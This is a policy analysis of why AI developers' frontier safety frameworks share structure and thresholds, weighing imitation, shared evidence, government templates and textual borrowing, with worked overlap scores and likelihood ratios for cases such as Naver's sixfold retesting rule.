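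| Imitation | The follower comes after the leader | The leader's, including mistakes | The leader, or nobody | Little difference, since anyone can read a public framework | The follower revises when the leader does |
| Imposed template | After the template, often just before a deadline | The template's headings and phrases | The template or the law | Those with a duty to follow it are more alike | The shared parts stay put until the template changes |

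Some of the most noticeable facts about the frameworks, such as their similar general meaning and the order in which they came out, fit every explanation. Silence about sources is nearly as uninformative, because companies seldom announce that they have copied a competitor. Timing can rule out some causes. For example, the Seoul commitments came too late to have shaped the two earliest frameworks. But publication dates can only rule out copying from public documents, and a company may have seen a draft earlier.

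A shared arbitrary detail is much better evidence that the documents weren't written independently, and the odder the detail, the stronger the evidence. The strength of the evidence is the chance of a match if the documents have a common source, divided by the chance of a match if they don't. For example, xAI's definition of a catastrophe and California's law both use a figure of $1 billion. If a third of people writing such a definition alone would pick that round number, the match favours borrowing by three to one at most. A match on a figure that only one writer in a hundred would choose could favour it by a hundred to one.

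Even when frameworks share a very odd detail, five explanations remain possible. Choosing among them requires finding out whether the detail first appeared in a study, an adviser's report, a shared body's paper, a rival's framework or a government document. Differences in detail also help. OpenAI and Anthropic chose different baseline years, so it is unlikely that either copied the other's threshold whole, though one could have copied the idea and picked its own year.

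Comparing developers that take part in private talks with those that don't should separate coordination from imitation, because outsiders can still read published frameworks. Simmons and colleagues describe a similar comparison, which favoured competition over emulation as an explanation for the spread of investment treaties. Developing countries were much more likely to sign these treaties when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so, while a shared region, language or colonial history made no difference.

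Developers' group memberships are less helpful for separating the explanations, because all five companies that have piloted risk assessments with METR also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Any similarity among them could come from either organisation. G42 and Magic are more useful cases because they have non-expert thresholds but were not among the six members whose thresholds the Forum compared. Talks inside the Forum can't easily explain these two companies' thresholds, unless the companies later imitated Forum members.

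How developers respond to new evidence offers the best chance of telling shared evidence from imitation. A developer that relies on a study should reconsider its thresholds when a better study contradicts it, whether or not its rivals do. An imitator should change its thresholds when the leader does, even without a new study. Anthropic has removed cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so any developers that imitate it should do the same.

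This test should include unwelcome evidence. Simmons and colleagues report Lee and Strang's finding that governments cutting public employment in the 1980s and 1990s responded strongly to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. Developers that cited only studies supporting their common threshold would appear to be learning, even though they were counting only the studies that fit existing professional opinion.

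If developers imitate one another for the sake of appearances, their practice may also lag behind their written frameworks. Simmons and colleagues mention that many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose only in the developed ones. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who work or recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies and found a similar gap between the companies' ethics practices and changes to their products. The safety frameworks agree more in their wording than in their tests. Imitation would produce this pattern, but so would shared evidence that was too vague to dictate a test.

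### Two hard cases

Suppose one company copies another's threshold because it trusts the other company's biologists. This is imitation, since the first company would have adopted whatever threshold the second had chosen. Yet the threshold still reflects the evidence the biologists relied on, and copying it may have been sensible. Simmons and colleagues concede that learning gradually becomes emulation as people rely more on shortcuts of this kind.

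How much a copied threshold adds to the evidence that the original is sound depends on whether the copier checked it. In the earlier invented example, a copied threshold kept the original's 30% chance of being too high. Suppose instead that the copier's staff would catch half of such mistakes and never reject a sound threshold. Out of 100 thresholds, they would then adopt 15 that are too high and 70 that are sound, so the chance that an adopted threshold is too high would fall to about 18%. Signs of checking, such as the copier's own trials or a reasoned departure from the original, therefore matter more than the label "imitation".

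The other hard case involves no copying. Two companies each hire their own biosecurity expert, and the experts recommend the same threshold because they trained in the same laboratory. Braun and Gilardi would call this a common norm, one that grows out of shared training and repeated contact, though it looks like independent arrival. It belongs with shared advisers, even though the companies have no adviser in common, because both recommendations trace back to the same teachers. The training may still have consisted largely of sound evidence. One way to find out is to give the same studies to experts who trained elsewhere and see if they choose the same threshold.

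Companies also choose their experts, so the direction of influence is uncertain. Simmons and colleagues discuss the University of Chicago economists who supposedly brought free-market policies to Latin America. Governments may have sent students to Chicago because they already wanted such policies. Similarly, a developer may hire an evaluator who already shares its views on thresholds, and the evaluator then appears to have caused the agreement.

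### Several causes at once

More than one of these explanations may be correct. Gilardi cites a study by Shipan and Volden of smoking restrictions in American cities, which found that cities learned from early adopters, competed with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and came under pressure from state governments. Braun and Gilardi object to calling independent choice a null hypothesis, because local causes usually matter alongside diffusion. A safety threshold could start with one developer's reading of the evidence, spread to a second by imitation, gain wider support in a shared body and end up in a government template, in which case all of these causes would have contributed to the last developer's decision to adopt it.

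Different similarities may also have different explanations. Pandemics are an obvious worry, so developers could have arrived at much of their agreement on domains independently. An imposed template could plausibly explain shared headings, but it would poorly explain the contrast between the biological and cyber thresholds unless it went into more detail on biology.

Shared evidence and shared advisers can explain that contrast between biology and cybersecurity if the developers had common sources for biology and none for cyberattacks. Imitation may explain it about as well, even though the cyber thresholds were just as easy to copy. DiMaggio and Powell connect imitation with technical uncertainty, and AI developers employ many software engineers and presumably few virologists, so they may have trusted their own judgement on hacking and looked to others on pathogens. If so, only evidence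 about where particular details originated, or how developers respond to a new study, could distinguish the two explanations.

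## How far government templates explain the common structure

Governments have told AI developers much about what a safety framework should contain but very little about where to set its thresholds. Their documents may explain some of the headings the frameworks share, but they don't explain the non-expert threshold well. Even the headings came only partly from governments, because the first government template drew on ideas already circulating at METR and Anthropic.

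### Britain's request and its paper of 2023

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas before the AI Safety Summit in November. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, first sent as a letter on 5 October, addresses the areas one by one in the government's order. On 27 October the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described possible good practice in each area. A companion page lists policies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Where those policies share headings, the obvious reason is that Donelan asked the companies to cover the same areas.

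The later safety frameworks mostly expand on just one of Britain's nine areas, "responsible capability scaling". A company that practises it decides in advance what level of risk will trigger which safeguards, and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. The other eight areas include labelling AI-generated material, which is not among the common elements METR found in the frameworks. Six of the eight came from promises that many leading companies had already made in July 2023, but responsible capability scaling did not.

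The British paper divides responsible capability scaling into seven practices:

- assess risks before developing and deploying a model, and keep monitoring it
- set risk thresholds in advance
- commit to particular safeguards at each threshold
- adapt the safeguards to the stage of development and deployment
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready
- share details with governments and other AI companies
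- set up internal accountability and outside checks.

Most of these have a counterpart in METR's list of common elements, so the paper could plausibly have influenced the structure of every framework except Anthropic's, which is older. OpenAI's framework appeared seven weeks after the paper.

The paper also advises companies in detail on how to write a threshold. They should tie it to bad outcomes and dangerous capabilities, and name observations specific enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had reached it. They should also consider a lower "buffer" threshold, so that they act before the model reaches the main one. But the government let companies decide how high to set the threshold. The paper's example of a suitable aim is to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. A separate section on testing mentions biological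 weapons, but not how skilled the person receiving help might be. If companies had taken their thresholds from this paper, they would probably agree most about cyberattacks, but they agree much more about biology.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued three days after the British paper, came closer to the non-expert threshold. It covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order was not a template for safety frameworks, but every developer except Anthropic could have read it before publishing one. It may well have helped make the non-expert the standard figure in discussions of biological risk. But the same definition also included a cyber danger, the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Anyone who attributes the common structure to the order would therefore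 have to explain why companies adopted the biological part more uniformly than the cyber part.

The British guidance left developers much room to set their own thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with seven of the government's more detailed recommendations. To judge whether Anthropic's thresholds were low enough, they had to borrow limits from other industries, where the highest tolerable rate for an accident that kills at least 1,000 people ranges from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years.

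Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach its fourth safety level when the risk from AI misuse in some field equalled the risk from all other sources. For biological catastrophes, Anderson-Samways and colleagues estimated the risk from other sources at about one every 100 years, which is 100 times the most lenient limit in their range. A company could choose any of these figures and still follow the British guidance, so Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted a government or industry body to develop standard thresholds.

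### Who copied whom

The British paper came out 38 days after Anthropic's policy and a month after METR published its own proposal. The government wrote that it was consolidating ideas from companies, researchers and civil society, and that it was not recommending any particular combination of policies. In the accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, it said that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action.

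The government appears to have copied companies, but government proposals also influenced companies. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) credited the framework that METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing, as well as "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. Just over two weeks later, in its answer to the British request, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for responsible capability scaling and agreed that such protocols were key to managing risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* then says, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy." "This" could mean Britain's support, but more likely means Anthropic's wish to see every frontier developer adopt such a policy. METR has the best claim to the original idea, since Anthropic named it as a source. The published documents cannot show how much officials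 and companies had discussed before publication.

In its *Policy Recap Q4 2023*, Anthropic said it hoped its policy would guide other developers and serve as a prototype for regulation. By then the British government had already offered leading developers a similar approach to consider, under a slightly different name.

That name reappeared in May 2024 in Google DeepMind's first framework. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". For the term, Google DeepMind cited the British paper, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, in that order. It also thanked METR for its expertise. The British paper had drawn on early company practice, and Google DeepMind then followed that practice as part of a recognised approach. Treating the British paper as separate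 support for the approach therefore partly counts Anthropic and METR twice.

Google DeepMind seems to have drawn on these sources more for its method than for its list of dangers. The four core components of its framework are identifying dangerous capability levels, detecting when a model reaches them, planning safeguards in advance and involving outsiders where appropriate. All four have close parallels in the British paper. But Google DeepMind attributed its choice of risk domains to its own preliminary research. Unlike the British list of dangerous capabilities, its list includes automated AI research and leaves out manipulation.

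Later versions show the influence of government vocabulary more clearly. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced "Responsible Capability Scaling" with "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", close to the term in the Seoul commitments. In September, two months after the EU's Code of Practice came out, Google DeepMind changed this to "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", which matches the Code. The September version also replaced "powerful capabilities" with "high-impact capabilities", a term from the AI Act. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps both changes.

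An imposed template should produce this pattern of shared wording that stays the same until the template changes. But Google DeepMind was relabelling a method it already had, since the first core component of its framework is still to identify the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous without further safeguards.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments turned the British suggestions into public promises. The first six of their eight numbered paragraphs correspond closely to parts of the frameworks that Amazon and Microsoft published in February 2025. The table uses the passages that METR quotes from the two frameworks and, for the last two rows, METR's list of their common elements.

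| Seoul paragraph | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout the model's life | Tests for critical capabilities, then tests again with safeguards in place | A check of leading indicators, then a "deeper capability assessment" |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Low, medium, high and critical levels |
| III. Explain the safeguards, including security for unreleased weights | "Safety Measures" and "Security Measures" | Safeguards that keep the risk at medium, and encrypted weights for high-risk models |
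| IV. Say what happens at a threshold, and in the extreme neither develop nor deploy | No deployment until safeguards are adequate | A pause in development and deployment |
| V. Keep improving the methods | A process for updating the framework | The same, plus work on best practice with other companies |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Accountability arrangements | Accountability arrangements |

Paragraph VII calls for public transparency, which the companies partly provided by publishing their frameworks. Paragraph VIII calls for them to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company that involves none could comply by saying so.

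The match is close but incomplete. Paragraph IV covers both development and deployment. Amazon promises not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but METR finds no condition under which it would stop developing one. The match also does not show that Amazon or Microsoft worked from the Seoul text. Google DeepMind's first framework appeared four days before the commitments and fits their first four paragraphs about as well. It provides for regular testing, capability thresholds, two kinds of safeguards and a possible halt to development or deployment. Amazon and Microsoft could have found the same outline in that framework or in Anthropic's policy.

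*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the Seoul commitments probably came out of negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. It is therefore also doubtful that governments imposed the text on the companies. CSIS describes the wider pattern as "coevolution", in which the same few companies, academics and campaign groups contributed to rules in several places at once. If the companies helped to write the Seoul text, some of the similarity that looks like companies following a government template is the result of coordination that governments hosted.

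The UK government's published text gives almost no guidance on where thresholds should lie. Under Paragraph II, companies should set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They should explain how they chose them, give examples and take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. But the text does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI models or automated AI research, and it does not require capability thresholds. Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else. A company could therefore keep every promise in the text without writing a non-expert threshold.

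Governments put off setting shared thresholds. As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to work on them, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* later found that there were still no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking AI capabilities to it.

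The UK's AI Security Institute published a guide in early 2025, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which covers risk assessment, mitigation and governance. It gives companies a fuller outline than the Seoul text but still leaves them to choose their own thresholds. The guide summarises practices that companies and researchers had already developed. It came out around the time of the Paris summit, so it cannot have had much effect on the frameworks that companies finished for that deadline, unless they saw drafts.

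### The same promise with different results

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA signed the same Seoul text as the other developers, yet METR finds no capability thresholds in their frameworks. This suggests that signing the text was not enough to make developers adopt capability thresholds.

The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA also differ in structure from the other nine. METR lists eight elements besides capability thresholds. These three frameworks contain 14 of a possible 24 (58%), while the nine with capability thresholds contain 66 of a possible 72 (92%). Only three elements appear in all twelve frameworks. The Seoul commitments could explain those shared elements, but they can't by themselves explain why nine of the companies went on to write much fuller and more similar documents.

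Naver signed the Seoul text in May 2024 and published its framework that summer without capability thresholds. Magic published its framework the same summer with a non-expert threshold, but did not sign until 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Magic could have read the Seoul text before signing it, but it could also have read Anthropic's policy, which gave far more guidance on what a threshold looks like.

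The three exceptions are hard to interpret. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA may have thought their models unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. They may also have believed that they were complying, since the Seoul text allows thresholds based on how people use a model. NVIDIA, for example, sorts risks by intended use and autonomy as well as by capability. Or they may have done less than they promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on the security of model weights. Whichever explanation is right, signing the commitments wasn't enough to make a company adopt capability thresholds, let alone set them at a particular level.

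Government templates explain a modest share of the frameworks' common structure and very little of their content. They gave companies a deadline, a name for the document and a short list of parts to include. The companies that wrote similar biological thresholds must have found the substance elsewhere, in their own analysis, shared evidence and advice, or one another's frameworks.

### When the template becomes law

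Similarities that appeared after the middle of 2025 often have a legal cause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one level their model hasn't reached, for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory that thought one of these dangers exaggerated would still have to write about it. Google DeepMind's first framework had no threshold for manipulation, while the version it published two months after the Code has one for "harmful manipulation". The company may have been worried about manipulation anyway, but the new threshold is weak evidence of that because the Code would explain it. Earlier frameworks are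 therefore better evidence of what companies would choose freely, and agreement between frameworks from this later period shows little about it.

| Document | Force | How to define a threshold | Dangers it names | Sets the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British paper, 2023 | Guidance | By outcomes linked to dangerous capabilities | Several, as examples | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary promise | By capabilities, risk, safeguards, setting or other factors | None | No |
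| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary route to meeting legal duties | By capabilities, in measurable levels | Four | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | Law | By capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control | No |

These laws also draw partly on the companies' own practices. CSIS found that the most far-reaching American state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed. Some of the wording may also have come from companies. The Code describes the danger from weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which resembles the language of Biden's order. But Microsoft had used nearly the same words five months before the final Code, in a critical level for models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled actor.

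## How to find and read textual borrowing

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) shares wording with other companies' documents and with government documents. It gives its critical rating to any model able to "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs". Google DeepMind (2024) had published the same thirteen words nine months earlier. Two teams are very unlikely to write thirteen identical words independently, so Microsoft almost certainly took them from Google DeepMind or from a source both companies used.

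Textual borrowing of this kind is easy to find in test schedules, rating scales and descriptions of AI research. It is much harder to find in the non-expert thresholds, even though developers agree more on these thresholds than on most other parts of their frameworks.

### Comparing two documents

The first step is to establish when each framework was published, since a company can't copy a document that doesn't exist yet. Naver's English page is dated 7 August 2024, but Naver announced its framework on 17 June. Using the later date would more than double the apparent gap between Naver's framework and Google DeepMind's. Old versions also matter, because a comparison of current documents would miss anything that developers took from a rule that has since changed. In 2024 Google DeepMind planned to retest its models at fixed multiples of effective compute. By version 3.0, in the passage on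 timing that METR quotes, the company reassessed a model when it had "meaningful new capabilities". Some companies make earlier versions easier to trace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a changelog that dates them.

The next step is to compare passages that serve the same purpose, such as two descriptions of help for novices. Comparing whole documents works less well, because one copied sentence is hard to spot among thousands of other words.

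Then count the shared wording. A simple overlap score takes the three-word sequences that both passages contain and divides them by all the distinct three-word sequences in the two passages together. If one passage has *a* distinct sequences, the other has *b*, and they share *s*, the score is

*s* / (*a* + *b* − *s*)

The score is 0 if the passages share no sequence and 1 if their wording is identical.

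Two biological thresholds show how this works. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model critical if it gave improved "assistance that enables anyone to be able to create a known CBRN threat". Microsoft rates a model critical if it greatly reduces "the barriers to a low-skilled actor developing and delivering a known CBRN threat". Each quotation has 13 words and therefore 11 three-word sequences. The quotations share two of these, "a known CBRN" and "known CBRN threat", out of 11 + 11 − 2 = 20 distinct sequences, so the score is 2/20, or 10%.

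The table shows the same calculation for other passages. One comes from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable.

| Subject of the passages | Documents | Shared sequences | Distinct sequences | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for people with little skill (critical level) | OpenAI 2023, Microsoft 2025 | 2 | 20 | 10% |
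| Help for experts (critical level) | OpenAI 2023, Microsoft 2025 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Faster AI research | Magic, Anthropic (version 2.2) | 5 | 16 | 31% |
| Full automation of AI research | Google DeepMind 2024, Microsoft 2025 | 11 | 26 | 42% |
| Publishing updates to the framework | METR's template, Microsoft 2025 | 8 | 19 | 42% |

A similarity score does not show who copied whom. Magic and Anthropic both describe a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective" scaling, with Magic adding the word "compute". Magic, the smaller company, may well have used the phrase first, because it published its policy in the summer of 2024 and Anthropic did not replace its own first version until October. Both could also have taken it from somebody else.

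The score also misses light rewriting. The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the danger as a model that can no longer be "reliably directed, modified, or shut down" by people. With exact matching, the two phrases share one three-word sequence, "or shut down". They share four if "direct" and "directed" are treated as the same word, and "modify" and "modified" are too. The Code came out in July 2025, so it is the likely source.

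Researchers have used similar methods to trace model legislation, bills that interest groups draft for lawmakers to adopt. The Legislative Influence Detector, which a team at the University of Chicago built, searches American state bills for passages that match model bills or bills from other states. The broadest comparisons of safety frameworks examine content rather than wording. METR checks them for nine elements, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores them on 65 criteria. Neither comparison can distinguish a company that copied a rival's sentence from one that thought of the same safeguard independently. A systematic study of text reuse would have to compare every dated version of all twelve frameworks, along with the templates and government documents their authors could have read.

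Even a thorough word count would only produce candidates, so the last step is to look for shared arbitrary details, such as how often a model is retested. Almost any interval is possible, so a match is stronger evidence of borrowing than similar descriptions of a novice, which two authors will sometimes write independently. Translation and paraphrase also break up three-word sequences but leave numbers intact.

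### Google DeepMind's sixfold rule and Naver's

The clearest case is a pair of numbers that Google DeepMind and Naver both used. On 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it was aiming to evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model after its main training run. On 17 June, Naver announced that it would assess its most capable systems every three months, with an extra evaluation if their capabilities rose more than sixfold ("when performance increases by 6x" in the English version, Naver 2024).

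The number stayed the same, but its meaning changed from six times the effective compute to six times the performance. Google DeepMind roughly estimates that six times the effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Six times the performance is very different, and on many tests it is impossible, because a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly can't improve to 240%.

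A paraphrase could easily have caused the change. Google DeepMind's footnote describes effective compute as "a measure of the performance of a foundation model", and someone paraphrasing it in a hurry might keep "performance" and drop the rest. Naver also notes that the amount of computing can indicate capability, which suggests that Naver had something like effective compute in mind.

The number six also has a purpose in Google DeepMind's framework. The company wanted its early warning tests to go off before a model came within a factor of six of a dangerous level. If that level were 600 units of effective compute, in invented units, the warning would go off by 100. A model with 99 units might not set it off, but its next test, due after a sixfold increase, would come at 594 units, just below the dangerous level. If the company tested only at every tenfold increase, the model could reach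 990 units before its next test.

Naver has no capability thresholds, so its sixfold rule does not protect a margin below one. A fourfold or tenfold rule would work the same way. When a number makes sense in an earlier document but seems arbitrary in a later one, that is a good sign that the later document borrowed it from the earlier one.

But the borrowing was selective. Google DeepMind's framework had seven capability levels, including one for a model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and Naver adopted none of them. Naver also had ideas of its own or from elsewhere. It defines loss of control as "severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase that isn't in Google DeepMind's framework. If Naver did copy Google DeepMind, it copied a timetable rather than a threshold. The case then shows that developers read one another's frameworks closely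 enough to take numbers from them.

### How much the match is worth

A likelihood ratio, the chance of a match with copying divided by the chance without it, puts a rough value on this coincidence.

Suppose that a company writing such a rule alone would choose one of six multiples (2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 10) and one of four intervals (1, 3, 6 or 12 months). That makes 24 possible pairs. If all are equally likely, Naver had a 1 in 24 chance of matching Google DeepMind's pair by accident. Suppose also that a company that copies keeps both numbers half the time and otherwise changes at least one. Then

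(1/2) / (1/24) = 12

The match is 12 times as likely if Naver copied as if it did not. Someone who had put the chance of copying at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) should now put it at 80% (odds of 12 to 3).

These figures are illustrative, and the ratio is quite sensitive to them. The pairs are unlikely to be equally popular, because companies already report and plan by the quarter, and Naver describes its tests as quarterly. If half of all companies would choose three months, the chance of an accidental match doubles to 1 in 12 and the ratio falls to 6. If instead copiers usually adapt what they take, and keep both numbers only one time in ten, the ratio falls from 12 to 2.4.

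Searching several companies' documents for a match also makes a coincidence more likely. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Naver each published both a multiple and an interval. If the three companies chose independently from 24 combinations, the chance that at least two would match is about 12%, roughly three times the chance for two companies named in advance. Using 12% brings the ratio down to about 4.

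Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because both numbers were already in print. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold safety buffer so that tests would raise an alarm well before a model became dangerous. Google DeepMind, which cited Anthropic's policy, used the same buffer and also called for tests at every sixfold increase in compute. Naver could therefore have taken its numbers from Anthropic, or from an adviser who knew both documents.

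Anthropic's policy is a less natural source for Naver's pair of numbers, because its sentence about when to test gives four, not six. But suppose a company working from that policy alone would still have ended up with Naver's pair a quarter of the time. The match would then favour Google DeepMind over Anthropic as the source by only two to one. There is fairly strong evidence that Naver's numbers came from somebody else's framework, but only modest evidence that it was Google DeepMind's.

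Matches between rounder figures are even weaker evidence of borrowing. In 2023 Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Three months later OpenAI used "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage". OpenAI had read such policies, since it credited other organisations for publishing them. But anyone describing an enormous loss will choose between billions, tens of billions, hundreds of billions and trillions. If a developer writing independently is equally likely to choose any of the four, the match is at most four times as likely with borrowing as without it.

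### Borrowed labels and scales

Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" differ by one word from the "Critical Capability Levels" that Google DeepMind had introduced nine months before, and Google DeepMind had explained that its levels "describe thresholds". But the words are ordinary, and in the meantime the Seoul commitments had called for every signatory to set thresholds. The two companies' definitions of their terms share no three-word sequence. The thresholds also differ in content. Amazon's biological threshold requires a model to help someone "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, while Google DeepMind's at the time was about developing one. Amazon may have borrowed the name, but that would be very little evidence of how it chose the threshold.

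The word "tracked" has spread in a similar way, though this could easily be coincidence. OpenAI used "Tracked Risk Categories" in 2023, Microsoft used "tracked capabilities" in 2025, and Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in 2026.

Microsoft's scale of low, medium, high and critical also looks like weak evidence of borrowing at first. OpenAI used the same four words in 2023, but security engineers already used them to grade software flaws, and either company could have taken them from there. The content of each level is better evidence than its name.

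| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | No answer, or information that is already public |
| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps an existing expert develop a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps someone with basic training create a threat | Helps an expert develop and deliver a novel threat, or helps someone with a science education do so with a known one |
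| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat, helps anyone create a known one, or does all the engineering itself | Helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for someone with low skills |

At each of the top two levels, Microsoft and OpenAI both pair an expert developing a novel threat with a less skilled person developing an easier one. Independent authors could have organised this in many other ways, such as grading threats by the number of likely deaths or keeping experts and novices on separate scales. Both companies also require a model to be at medium or below, after safeguards, before release. Microsoft probably worked from OpenAI's table or from something derived from it.

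Microsoft's own account doesn't settle the question. The company traces its framework to the Seoul commitments and credits unnamed internal and external experts for help with its list of capabilities.

Microsoft added delivery to the high level, replaced OpenAI's example of an introductory biology course with a science education, and left out the case of a model that does the engineering itself. These changes suggest that somebody thought about each step, so Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI counts for more than a straight copy would, but less than a threshold that a company designed from scratch.

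The resemblance is much harder to see in the current documents, because OpenAI's 2025 framework keeps only the high and critical levels and no longer has a critical level for helping people with little skill.

### METR's templates

METR has published sample frameworks that companies can adapt. On its page *Published company policies*, METR says these are illustrative only and not recommendations, and offers to talk to developers exploring such policies. Two companies that fill in the same template will share wording even if neither has read the other's framework.

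METR's template for pre-frontier developers calls for a full evaluation of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and for an evaluation at least every six months. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the same two thresholds. The policy's first version also had the fourfold rule but set the interval at three months, so the template matches the later version.

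Anthropic's fourfold rule is older than METR's template, which cites a paper from December 2024. But Anthropic thanked METR for "substantial advice" on the 2023 policy, so METR may have suggested the number. If another developer now adopted the same figures, four times and six months, a reader could not tell from the numbers alone whether they came from Anthropic's policy or METR's template.

Microsoft's framework shares wording with this template as well as a number. Both describe a model that is "prompted and scaffolded", perhaps with "a multi-agent setup". In the template, the model is connected to whatever "tools and plugins will maximize its odds of success", and in Microsoft's framework, to whichever "tools and plugins will maximize its performance". Both documents also contain a sentence beginning "Any updates to our practices will be reviewed" and mention a good-faith attempt to determine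 what a model can do.

It isn't clear which text came first. The template has no date, and its citation shows only that METR finished the present version in December 2024 or later. Microsoft published in February 2025. A company seems more likely to tidy up a template than METR is to roughen a company's polished prose, but the dates fit either order, and both texts could come from an earlier draft. Microsoft did not take the fourfold rule. Instead, it checks any model that uses more than 10²⁶ operations in its initial training.

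METR's template offers little wording for a biological threshold. Its introduction gives an example of a dangerous capability, enabling someone without expertise to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon, but METR leaves a blank line in the table where a company must define its threshold. Companies could copy a retesting schedule or an update process from the template word for word, but each would still have to write its own biological threshold.

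METR also borrows from companies. The first edition of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, from spring 2025, draws mainly on a draft of the EU's Code and secondarily on METR's collection of company policies. Its threshold for AI research combines Magic's "dramatic acceleration" in "the rate of effective compute scaling" with Google DeepMind's "AI R&D pipeline" and "fraction of human labor costs". For biology, the framework refers to "expert-level, interactive guidance". Magic had written "expert-level guidance", and Amazon had written "expert-level, interactive instruction".

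METR released this document into the public domain, so companies can copy it without credit. Later frameworks that share its wording could therefore be repeating language from Magic, Amazon or Google DeepMind that they took from METR's document.

The August 2025 edition of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* relies on companies' decisions as well as their words. It notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions because their models might have reached a biological threshold. It then presumes that any model with similar scores on biological tests has also reached the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. This is a sensible shortcut for a small company that can't afford its own laboratory trials. But a company that adopted the clause would be applying the judgement of Anthropic,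 OpenAI and Google, so regulators should not count its threshold as a separate opinion.

### One idea in eight wordings

The non-expert thresholds of December 2025, by contrast, have little wording in common. In the sentences where the eight developers describe help to the less skilled person (for Microsoft, the sentence for its high level), no two developers share a three-word sequence, so all 28 pairs have an overlap score of zero.

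A score of zero does not show that the eight developers wrote their thresholds independently. Microsoft's high level for less skilled people and OpenAI's from 2023 also have a score of zero, even though the two companies' scales match step by step. A company can adopt an idea and word it differently, and it has good reasons to do so with a threshold. A threshold could one day stop a product launch, so lawyers, scientists and executives presumably all want a say in its wording. They are unlikely to argue for long over how the company will announce updates.

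If some of the developers borrowed the idea, there should be traces in the details, and a few appear in their examples of who counts as a non-expert. Anthropic mentions undergraduate degrees in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and Microsoft mentions a "STEM education". OpenAI's 2023 example was an introductory undergraduate biology course, and G42 later wrote of "only introductory biology experience". A science degree is an obvious example, so the match between Anthropic and Microsoft is weak evidence of borrowing. The match between OpenAI and G42 is more specific, but a single phrase is still limited evidence.

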